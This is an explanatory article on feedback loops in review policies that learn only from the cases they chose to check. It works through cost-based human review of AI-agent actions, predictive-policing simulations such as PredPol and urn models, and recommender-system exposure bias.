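# Feedback loops in review policies that learn from their own selected labels

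## Review policies and the labels they produce

A review policy is a rule that decides which cases a person checks and which pass unchecked. Banks apply such rules to card payments, and companies that run AI agents apply them to the actions of those agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An organisation can refit its rule using the verdicts its reviewers have recorded. Those verdicts exist only for the cases the rule selected, so each version of the rule affects the data used to fit the next. In this feedback loop, a wrong estimate about the unchecked cases can persist as long as nobody checks them.

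A company might have an agent that issues refunds, changes files and sends messages to customers. For each type of action, the company can either have a person review every action before it takes effect or let the actions go ahead with no human check, which is called auto-approval.

Real systems look much like this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes agents that send emails, update customer records and handle refunds. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, approval is a setting on each tool. When the setting is on, the agent's run pauses before a step such as cancelling an order until someone approves or rejects it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents may edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory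 or submitting a computing job.

OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The obvious source of that confidence is the record of what reviewers found.

### The break-even rate

Write *c* for the cost of one review, *L* for the loss from one error that nobody catches, and *p* for the share of actions of a given type that are wrong. An unreviewed action then costs *pL* on average. A reviewed action costs *c*, and nothing more as long as the reviewer catches the error. Review is the cheaper option when

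*pL* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/*L*.

The ratio *c*/*L* is the break-even rate. In the running example, a review costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $50, so the break-even rate is 2%. If 5% of refunds are wrong, approving one unchecked costs $2.50 on average, so a $1 review is worth its cost. If 1% are wrong, the average loss is 50 cents, and the review costs twice what it saves.

The company can only estimate *p*. When its estimate for an action is above a set level, called the review threshold, it sends the action to a person. A company that trusts its cost figures will set the threshold at the break-even rate.

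W. Edwards Deming, the American authority on quality control, proposed the same ratio in 1986 for factories deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. Baudin (2017) explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that the factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. It inspects every part if the share of defectives is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower. Baudin accepts the logic but warns that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess. Most of it is damage to the company's reputation, and a defect does more harm the further it travels before anyone finds it. The $50 in the running example deserves the same caution. If the true figure were $200, the break-even rate would be 0.5%.

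Reviewers also miss errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) accounts for errors that remain after review when it derives the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In this version, review is worthwhile when the error rate *p* exceeds *c*/*L* plus the probability that a reviewed item is still wrong. If *d* is the detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer notices, the condition becomes *p* > *c*/(*dL*). If a reviewer notices four errors in five, the break-even rate in the example rises from 2% to 2.5%.

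The cost of a review also changes. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), time that a reviewer spends on one draft delays other tasks, and the cost of that delay raises the error risk at which a draft becomes worth checking. If a backlog doubled the effective cost of a review to $2, the break-even rate would rise from 2% to 4%, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same. Errors also differ in cost, so *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a separate threshold for each kind of prediction. The running example keeps *L* at $50 for all three types of action only to simplify the arithmetic.

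The break-even rule matters to the feedback loop mainly because it is all or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the cost of running an agent as a function of the share of its actions that nobody reviews. In the simple case, the cheapest policy is to review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review nothing. Partial review can be cheapest when unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In the book's example, where the harm is about a third of the review cost, the best share to review is about a fifth.

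Reviewing nothing below the break-even rate is sound advice when the company knows the error rate. But when it has only an estimate, a type of action whose estimated rate falls just below break-even goes from full review to none, and the company stops getting verdicts on it.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the company starts cautiously and reviews the first 200 actions of each type. The loop then runs like this.

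1. The company divides errors found by reviews done. Reviewers found 10 wrong refunds (5%), 5 wrong file changes (2.5%) and 2 wrong messages (1%).
2. It compares each estimate with the 2% threshold. Refunds and file changes go to a person, and messages go out unchecked.
3. Reviewers check the month's refunds and file changes, and record a label for each one: "error" or "no error".
4. At the end of the month the company adds the new labels to the old, estimates the error rates again and returns to step 2.

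Suppose the company misjudged two of the types by chance, and the true error rate is 1% for file changes and 3% for messages. Neither misjudgement would be surprising. At a true rate of 1%, five or more errors turn up in 200 reviews about 5% of the time. At a true rate of 3%, two or fewer turn up about 6% of the time. In that case, the company is paying for unnecessary reviews of file changes and letting through messages that it ought to check.

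A month later, reviewers have checked another 1,000 file changes and found about 10 errors. The pooled estimate is now 15 in 1,200, or 1.25%, and the company correctly stops reviewing file changes. In the same month, the agent has sent 1,000 messages, about 30 of them wrong. These errors cost the company about $1,500, while reviewing the messages would have cost $1,000. The estimate for messages is still 2 in 200, and it will be the same next month because the company isn't reviewing any messages.

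The table shows what each kind of outcome leaves behind in the records.

| | A person reviewed the action | Auto-approved action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action was right** | Label "no error"; the $1 review changed nothing | No label; the company saved $1 |
| **The action was wrong** | Label "error"; the review prevented a $50 loss | No label; the company lost $50 |

When a review policy overestimates the chance of error, it sends correct actions to review, and enough of the resulting "no error" labels will lower the estimate. Errors among auto-approved actions produce no labels, so they can't raise an estimate that is too low. The policy's corrections therefore lead only to less review.

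A needless review wastes at most $1, while wrongly allowing an action, the mistake that leaves no trace, can cost the company up to $49 more than reviewing it would have. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a similar imbalance in a model of a worker who checks AI drafts. When errors are common enough, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold costs nearly five times as much as underestimating it tenfold. He also ran a small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, telling it either the drafter's true error rate or a tenth of that rate. With the lower rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

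The right-hand column of the table is sometimes partly filled in. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) points out that outcomes in fraud detection often arrive later through disputes, chargebacks and investigations. In the running example, a customer whose refund was too small will probably complain later, while one whose refund was too large probably won't. Complaints therefore fill in part of the column but give a biased picture of the rest.

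Selected labels are labels that exist only for the cases a policy chose to check. The usual term in machine learning is "selective labels", from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. A closely related problem in medicine has been called verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). When doctors choose only some patients for the definitive examination, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in credit, financial auditing, hiring, policing and content moderation.

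The decision that produces a label affects which mistakes stay hidden. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When human loan officers had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could see who was right by checking whether the borrower had repaid it. When the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to check. Lending records therefore hide mistakes caused by too much caution. In agent review, people check the actions they doubt, so the records instead hide mistakes caused by too much trust.

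More frequent refitting does not solve the problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lending loop in which the lender observes repayment only for applicants who pass a threshold. They construct an unchanging population of two groups, and the deployed model accepts only the smaller group, a tenth of the total. Refitting the model once on that group moves it to one end of its permitted range, whereas refitting it on the whole population would have put it at the other end.

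### Three faults

A company can get a wrong estimate from this loop in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix.

A review policy can count recorded errors without counting how many actions were checked. If the log holds 12 wrong refunds and 2 wrong messages, refunds look six times worse. But if reviewers checked 1,000 refunds and only 50 messages, the error rates are 1.2% and 4%, and the company is focusing on the wrong type. Predictive policing has the same weakness when a model uses recorded crime as a measure of crime, since patrols record what happens where they go. Dividing the number of errors by the number of checks corrects for this, but it requires a log of every check, including those that found nothing, and assumes that the checked actions are typical of their type. If reviewers pick out messages that look odd, the error rate among those messages will overstate the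 rate among the rest.

Treating unchecked cases as clean is a different fault, and a software default can introduce it without anyone choosing it. Suppose the agent has sent 10,000 messages, of which reviewers checked 200 and found 6 wrong. The estimated error rate should be 3%. If the database marks every message as "no error" unless a reviewer has objected, the estimate becomes 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%. That is fifty times lower and far below the threshold, and it falls further with every unread message. Recommender systems can make a similar mistake by counting a film the user never saw as one the user did not want. The company has to record "not checked" as a separate value and leave those cases out of the estimate.

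The last fault is to stop collecting data on a type. The company in the worked example divided by the number of reviews and never counted an unchecked message as clean, yet its estimate for messages stayed at 2 in 200 month after month. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, describes the same problem for a lender. When the lender stops accepting applicants, it also stops getting observations, so its estimate stops changing. Reworking the old records can't correct the estimate, because they don't contain the data needed. Someone has to check a few messages that the company's rule would let through, for instance by drawing them at random.

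The faults can also make each other worse. Once messages fall below the threshold, the company stops reviewing them. If its database then records these unreviewed messages as "no error", the estimated error rate falls every month instead of staying at 1%. Auto-approval appears more and more justified, while the agent still makes mistakes in 3% of its messages.

Researchers encountered these problems in policing and recommender systems before companies had AI agents to review. In 2020, Wei cited work on runaway feedback loops in predictive policing and a statistical correction for them. Those results serve as models for agent review, which has the same structure but a much shorter history. The match is not exact, because residents report crimes that no patrol saw, whereas the recipient of an agent's wrong message may never find out that it was wrong.

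## Predictive policing, where records follow the patrols

Predictive policing means forecasting crime from past police records and sending patrols where the forecast is highest. It is a review policy for places, since officers check some streets during a shift and not others. One of the most widely used products was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011. They derived it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to the American news outlet The Markup (2021).

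PredPol divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and estimates a crime rate for each one. The estimate for square *r* at time *t* is

λ*ᵣ*(*t*) = μ*ᵣ* + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here μ*ᵣ* is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over the square's past recorded crimes, which happened at times *tᵢ*. Each recorded crime raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ, and the rise fades at a speed set by ω. Officers then patrol the squares with the highest estimates.

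The method suits earthquakes because there are seismographs everywhere, a remark that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) takes from Haskins. Some crimes, however, enter the records only if a police officer is nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates *reported* crimes, which residents tell the police about, from *discovered* crimes, which officers come across on patrol.

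The amount of crime police discover can change enormously when patrols move. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on algorithms in policing, describes such a change in New York. When enforcing the law against possessing marijuana in public, police shifted their focus from transit and tourist areas to public housing projects in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for the offence rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those made by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. A forecast fitted to those arrests would have shown a crime wave in the housing projects, whether or not marijuana use there had increased.

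### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues model the loop using a town with two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. The same steps repeat every day.

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of its colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of that colour. Otherwise leave the urn as it is.

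The goal is for an area with 30% of the crime to receive 30% of the patrols. The model makes this easier than in real life, because the officer discovers crime at the true local rate, without prejudice, and crime rates never change.

Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates, so patrols should be split evenly, and that the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and on average makes 60% of the discoveries there. New balls therefore arrive in the same ratio as the old ones, and nothing moves the share of red balls back towards a half. Chance can move the share either way, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up, so it eventually settles.

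The place where it settles is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a standard family of probability distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with *n*₁ red balls and *n*₂ black ones, the probability density of a long-run red share *x* is proportional to

*x*^(*n*₁ − 1) (1 − *x*)^(*n*₂ − 1).

The average of this distribution is *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), the red share on the first day. The formula does not include the crime rate. A lower rate makes the urn fill more slowly but does not change the range of possible endings. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final red share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

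Larger starting records make the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. In police data from Oakland, California, the two regions with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 of them. If an urn starts with those numbers, the first region's share of patrols settles at 61.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. In about 19 runs out of 20, that share ends up between 59% and 65%, even if the two regions are identical.

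Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right share for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the urn starts evenly split, 52.4% of the new balls are black, which is correct. But once the urn itself reaches 52.4% black, the officer spends 52.4% of days in B, and 54.8% of the new balls are black. The ratio of black to red among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the black share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to 100%, so in the long run almost all patrols go to B, even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

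That result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, and we average out luck, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. B's share then passes the correct 52.4% after about nine years of daily patrols and takes more than 350 years to reach 60%. Bigger differences in crime make the share rise faster. A shorter memory does too, because a small urn gives each new discovery more weight. PredPol has a short memory, since it trains on a limited window of recent records.

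### Dividing by visits

In this urn model, the officer never completely stops visiting A. A's red balls stay in the urn, so one still comes up now and then. Each visit provides a new observation of A's crime rate, but the model's update rule uses it poorly.

Suppose the officer has made 9,000 visits to B and discovered 990 crimes, and 1,000 visits to A and discovered 100. Allocating patrols in proportion to the number of crimes discovered would give B 91% of them. Allocating them in proportion to crimes per visit, which is 11% in B and 10% in A, would give B 52.4%. Real data would be noisier. After 1,000 visits, the estimate for A has a margin of error of about two percentage points, too wide to tell 10% from 11%, but a rough rate is still a much better guide than the raw count.

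The error here comes from how the records are counted, as in the earlier comparison of wrong refunds with wrong messages. Ensign and colleagues correct for it by discarding some of the records from the area with more patrols. Neither this remedy nor the earlier one would help if a rule stopped sending patrols to an area altogether, as can happen in an urn model where old balls expire and the last red one disappears.

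Dividing recorded crimes by police visits requires a log of where officers went. PredPol's software can produce this data, which the company calls "dosage". When The Markup asked police departments for it, nearly all refused, many because they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access it. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days' worth out of nearly three years. An outsider trying to correct the crime records would therefore have crime counts but almost no visit counts to divide them by.

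### Crimes that residents report

Reported crimes weaken the loop because they add balls for an area whether or not the officer is there. Suppose that each area's reports arrive at a rate *r* and that a visit yields discoveries at a rate *d*. Give reports a weight *w* in the records and discoveries a weight 1 − *w*. The patrols settle when new balls arrive in the ratio that the urn already has. If *x* is the share of patrols that go to B, that happens when

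*x* / (1 − *x*) = [*w r*_B + (1 − *w*) *d*_B *x*] / [*w r*_A + (1 − *w*) *d*_A (1 − *x*)].

The first term in both the numerator and the denominator, which represents reports, does not depend on the patrols. The feedback comes from the second term, which does.

If the rates are again 10% and 11%, for both reports and discoveries, B's correct share of the patrols is 52.4%. B ends up with 53.6% if reports have half the weight, 62.4% if they have a tenth, and all the patrols if there are no reports. A modest supply of reports therefore prevents the runaway, but some error remains as long as discoveries have any weight and the areas differ. Ensign and colleagues observe that the error is small when the police nearly ignore discoveries or when the areas have similar crime rates, and that in the second case there is little reason to forecast at all. That is a fair point, but the error of about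 one percentage point when reports have half the weight would matter much less to a police chief than the error of 48 points when there are no reports.

These results assume that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, but the research that Isaac collects suggests they don't. In American surveys of victims from 1973 to 2005, the police heard about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-White victims and men were less likely to report. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of the city's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected. Reporting may also depend on police presence. In a study of 26 large American cities, having 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.5% higher rate of reporting for household thefts.

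### Simulations in Oakland and Baltimore

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes in a city, so it is hard to tell how far police records differ from the crimes actually committed. For *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac, working with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), used a national health survey and a synthetic population with Oakland's demographic make-up to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-White, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

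Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to make a forecast for each day of 2011. If officers had followed the forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. This shows that the forecasts reproduced the pattern in the records, but it doesn't demonstrate a feedback loop because the forecasts had no effect on later data.

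In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% each day to the number of crimes observed in the squares that the algorithm had targeted, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rate in other squares, rose well beyond its level in the first run. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, so the run shows what the algorithm does with extra discoveries if patrols produce them.

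Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model. They compared the region with the most drug incidents, which they call Top1, first with the region that had the second most and then with a region picked at random. The historical incidents supplied the starting balls, and the estimates of daily drug use served as the true crime rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They ran each comparison 1,000 times, simulating 1,000 days each time. The last row below applies the balance equation to their rates, with half the weight on reports.

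| | Top1 and the runner-up | Top1 and a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Top1's share of those records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Top1's correct share of patrols | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Urn with discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Urn with half the weight on reports | 60% | 66% |

They then replaced the urn with the PredPol algorithm itself, trained it on the previous 180 days of records, and ran it for a simulated year 300 times. The share of patrols going to Top1 fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct value, but it did not rise to 100% as it had with the urn. The urn model explains why a forecast can drift away from the truth, but it poorly predicts how a particular product will behave.

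Each of those studies either holds crime fixed or replays a single year of one offence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses actual crime records from Baltimore, which vary by season and neighbourhood. The simulation covers 300 days from the start of 2019. One officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, two have a 75% chance, and so on. The detected crimes then go into the data used to plan the next day's patrols.

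They compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. One version used the past month of records and the other used at least a year. They ran each of eight settings 20 times. The settings differed in the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none.

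Patrols generally became more concentrated over time. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the hot spots method with a short memory, and in only three under the hot spots method with a long memory. Even so, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and it was usually the fairest of the three methods over the whole period. A city that replaced PredPol with ordinary hot spots policing would still have a feedback loop.

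The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods changed less regularly, growing in some settings and shrinking in others. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification "could temporarily subside and then intensify again". They attribute this to crime sometimes rising in a neighbourhood that the forecast had not favoured. The gap narrows as patrols gradually move there, and can reopen in the other direction once they have arrived. PredPol's patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The loop widens existing differences in recorded crime, and which neighbourhoods have more recorded crime depends on the city and on the crimes that the police choose to count.

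The Baltimore model simplifies by treating the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, using the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, and assuming that patrols do not prevent any crime.

### The dispute over PredPol

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland study in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. He said the company did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. Oakland's police were not using PredPol.

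This is a good defence under the urn model. A burglary usually enters the records because the victim calls the police, so most of the balls would enter the urn regardless of where the police patrol. If the police feed the software only crimes of that kind, the runaway result does not apply.

Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the health survey gave them something to compare the police records with, and no such source exists for most offences. Their argument was about any model that uses police records without correcting for bias. Reports from the public are biased too, she wrote, because some communities report more of their crimes than others. She also defended using home addresses to locate drug crime, since about 65% of the incidents in the data involved possession and most drug use happens indoors. The run with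 20% more crime did not depend on those estimates.

A simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues describe, supports Lum's point about reports. It used only crimes that victims had reported, and the models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom called the police. But this is a different fault from a feedback loop. If residents of one district report 60% of crimes and residents of another report 30%, the forecast will be wrong by the same factor of two this year and next. The error grows only if the patrols change how much people report. Her reply therefore shows that reported crime can mislead a forecast, but not that the error will keep growing.

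The company's factual claim that PredPol relies on reported crime has held up less well, because it is true for some customers and not for others. The Markup obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, made between 2018 and 2021, after Gizmodo found them unprotected on the internet. Nearly 9,600 of the predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, were for drug-related offences. Isaac cites earlier emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime for the San Francisco police among the things the software could predict. He also quotes an account of police in Kent, England, who added nuisance offences to their data in 2013.

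### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

PredPol's side of the argument has an experiment with real officers, which the simulations lack. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

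Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The maps were randomly assigned to show boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers were not told which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The analysis covers 510 days across the three divisions.

The racial make-up of arrests was much the same on days when patrols used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analysts' map. If the choice of map had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 70% of the time, or 40% of the time for arrests inside the boxes marked on the maps. Roughly twice as many arrests were made inside the boxes on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days (61 versus 33 in one division, 57 versus 34 in another and 208 versus 102 in the third). But the algorithm's boxes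 also contained two to three times as much reported crime, and arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes.

The result for whole divisions is weaker than it looks, because only about 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, and a change there could easily be missed in the division totals. The numbers inside the boxes are small. In the Southwest division, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests on the analysts' days (70%) and 158 of 208 on the algorithm's days (76%). A gap of that size could come from chance or from a real effect.

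Isaac reanalysed the arrests inside the boxes as rates per 100,000 residents and reported a significant increase only for Black residents. However, his statistical test is unsound because it treated these rates as counts of arrests. Dividing by population cannot change the ratio between the two kinds of day, since the same people lived in each division throughout, but it does change the size of the numbers that go into the test. Using rates per million would have made the same evidence look ten times stronger. Isaac argues more soundly that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

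The trial's main limitation for studying the feedback loop is its design. It compared algorithm days with analyst days from the same months, and both the algorithm and the analysts could draw on the same city's crime records. If patrols had gradually distorted those records, the distortion would have been present on both kinds of day, and the comparison would have missed it. Brantingham and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm's maps led to a different racial mix of arrests than the analysts' maps did, but they did not test what happens when a forecast learns from its own patrols for years. They also say that they cannot tell from their analysis whether arrests are biased to begin with, and that pessimism "may be warranted" if a forecast uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over.

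### From simulations to real patrols

A simulation can show that a rule goes wrong even when officers are fair and crime rates are stable, which means that a department cannot fix the problem just by training its officers better. It can also show which conditions make the problem worse. It cannot show how large the effect is in a real city, because its results depend on the assumptions that officers go where the forecast sends them, that they discover more crime as a result, and that those discoveries enter the data for the next forecast.

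The first of these assumptions is doubtful. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of PredPol's predictions, according to records obtained by The Markup, though the records may be incomplete. An official review in Los Angeles found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations and over an hour at some others. The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied data. If officers mostly ignored the predictions, the feedback would have been weak. The predictions were still concentrated in neighbourhoods with high arrest rates, so the software may have repeated old patterns without making them much worse.

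The best evidence on the second assumption comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), in which Jabri studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in the forecast, which changed the list of boxes that officers received. The software kept computing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes from that list before and after officers stopped receiving it.

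Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that it also increased recorded traffic incidents. These effects push the loop in opposite directions. When a patrol deters burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records, the box's estimate falls and the patrols move elsewhere. The urn model omits deterrence because its crime rates never change. Deterrence introduces a different error, because a street can look safe in the records only because officers have been patrolling it. With traffic offences, a patrol adds to the records and so attracts more patrols, provided that the forecast uses those offences. The forecast in Jabri's jurisdiction did not use them, but in Piscataway, The Markup found a significant number of predictions labeled "DUI/DWI/Traffic".

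## Recommender systems, where data covers only what was shown

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or products each user of a platform sees. It scores the candidates, usually by how likely the user is to click, watch or buy, and shows the highest-scoring ones. Users can respond only to what they see, and their responses train the next version of the system. The platform therefore learns very little about a video it shows to nobody, whereas police hear about many burglaries from victims, regardless of where officers patrol.

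Recommender data covers only the items users were shown, a problem called exposure bias. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that a missing click is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the item or never seen it. An item that was shown can also get a misleading label. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes the problem of competition, where an item looks worse than it is because it usually appears next to popular ones.

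As in agent review, the loop corrects only scores that are too high. If the system scores a video too high, users see it and scroll past, and the score falls. If it scores a video too low, nobody sees the video, so the score doesn't change.

### Skewed samples and changed tastes

A recommender platform's data leaves out whatever the platform didn't show, and its recommendations may change what people like. Discussions of feedback loops in recommender systems often merge these two effects. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) separate them in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, calling the first the model loop and the second the individual loop. These are two of the five types in a scheme from Pagan's *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023).

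A small model that De Pasquale and colleagues use shows the second effect on its own. A user's opinion on a topic is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and each recommendation *r* pulls it a little:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)*x*ₜ + α*r*ₜ.

The system shows content with *r* = 1 to users whose opinion is above 0.5 and content with *r* = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after 20 recommendations. The system had exact data on both opinions throughout, so better data would not have helped. Sometimes showing random content keeps opinions away from the extremes, but in this model it also reduces engagement.

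Only the first effect carries over directly to a review policy. The agent in the running example gets 3% of its messages wrong whether or not anyone reviews them. Reviewing fewer messages affects what the company knows about the agent but not how the agent behaves, unless the company retrains it on the reviewers' verdicts.

### A simulation with fixed tastes

In an early simulation study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) modelled communities of 100 users and held their tastes fixed to isolate the effect of the skewed sample. Ten new items arrive in each round, and each user picks one item they haven't had before. Users have a good but imperfect idea of what they will enjoy and favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place has to look about six times as attractive as the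 one in first place for a user to pick it instead.

Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the list:

- by overall popularity;
- by matching an item's attributes to the user (content filtering);
- by what the user's friends consumed (social filtering);
- by patterns in who consumed what (matrix factorization);
- at random;
- by the item's true value to the user, which no real system knows.

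The study measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had consumed, divided by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20/80, or 25%. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the study compared each score with the overlap the same users would have had under the ideal ordering.

When the systems were trained only once, similarity rose slightly above the ideal level and then came back down. When they were retrained every round, similarity rose above the ideal level and kept rising under every system except the random one. Among users paired at random, the popularity ranking raised similarity the most and content filtering the least.

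The recommendations did not become correspondingly more useful. A user clicks on the top item partly because it is at the top, but the retrained model attributes the click entirely to taste and recommends the item to similar users, who also click partly because of its position. Their choices become more alike even though their tastes have not changed. When overlap exceeds the ideal level, some users are therefore choosing items that suit them less well than others further down the list. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap, but this is only a correlation, and both could result from tastes that the model represents badly.

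The simulation also matters for testing new systems. A platform that tests them on old clicks favours those that resemble the old system, because the old system decided what people could click on. A company that tests a new review policy against old verdicts has the same problem. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could make the recommendations more useful and reduce the excess similarity. Like dividing crimes by patrol visits, reweighting helps only where there is some data.

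### A model in which tastes drift

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied the other effect in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item is a positive or negative number. Each time the item appears, the number moves a small step in one direction if the user clicks and in the other if they don't. The step is the same size either way but depends on the item.

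Suppose clicking an item raises the user's interest in it. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46 of a step per showing. At an interest of 3, the user clicks 95% of the time and the average rise is about 0.9 of a step. Below zero the pattern reverses, and each showing tends to lower the user's interest further.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests "degenerate" if their distance from the starting point grows without limit. In the weak form, the distance keeps reaching new highs but may shrink in between. In the strong form, it eventually passes any given level and stays above it. The term refers to this change in the user's interests, not to gaps in the platform's data.

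An accurate model can speed this up. A system with an exact model of the user's interests shows the items the user is most likely to click, the clicks strengthen those interests, and the same items stay on top. A system that makes mistakes recommends a wider range of items. In a simulation where the user saw five of 100 items at a time, the system with the exact model moved interests away from their starting point faster than two standard learning methods designed to try uncertain items. Random recommendations moved them the slowest. Under every system except the random one, the list quickly narrowed to the same five items.

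Continuous random exploration slows the drift because it shows each item less often. With five places and 100 items, an item appears one time in 20 instead of every time. If every item had the same step size, total drift would be about four and a half times slower under the paper's formulas, though it would never stop. But when Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the exact scores, interests drifted faster, because the noise brought in items with bigger steps that the ranking had left out. Adding more noise then slowed the drift.

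A growing pool of items can also help, because a steady supply of new items lets the system limit how often a user sees each one. With a fixed pool, at least one item has to keep coming up indefinitely. The system with exact knowledge did not limit repetition, though. It kept returning to the user's favourites, and their interests kept drifting however fast the pool grew.

The warning about accuracy does not apply to agent review, because a company that knew the true error rate of its agent's messages would make the right decision about them. Random checks help the company by supplying missing labels, whereas random recommendations help Jiang and colleagues' user by diluting the recommender's influence.

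### Newer simulations and reviews

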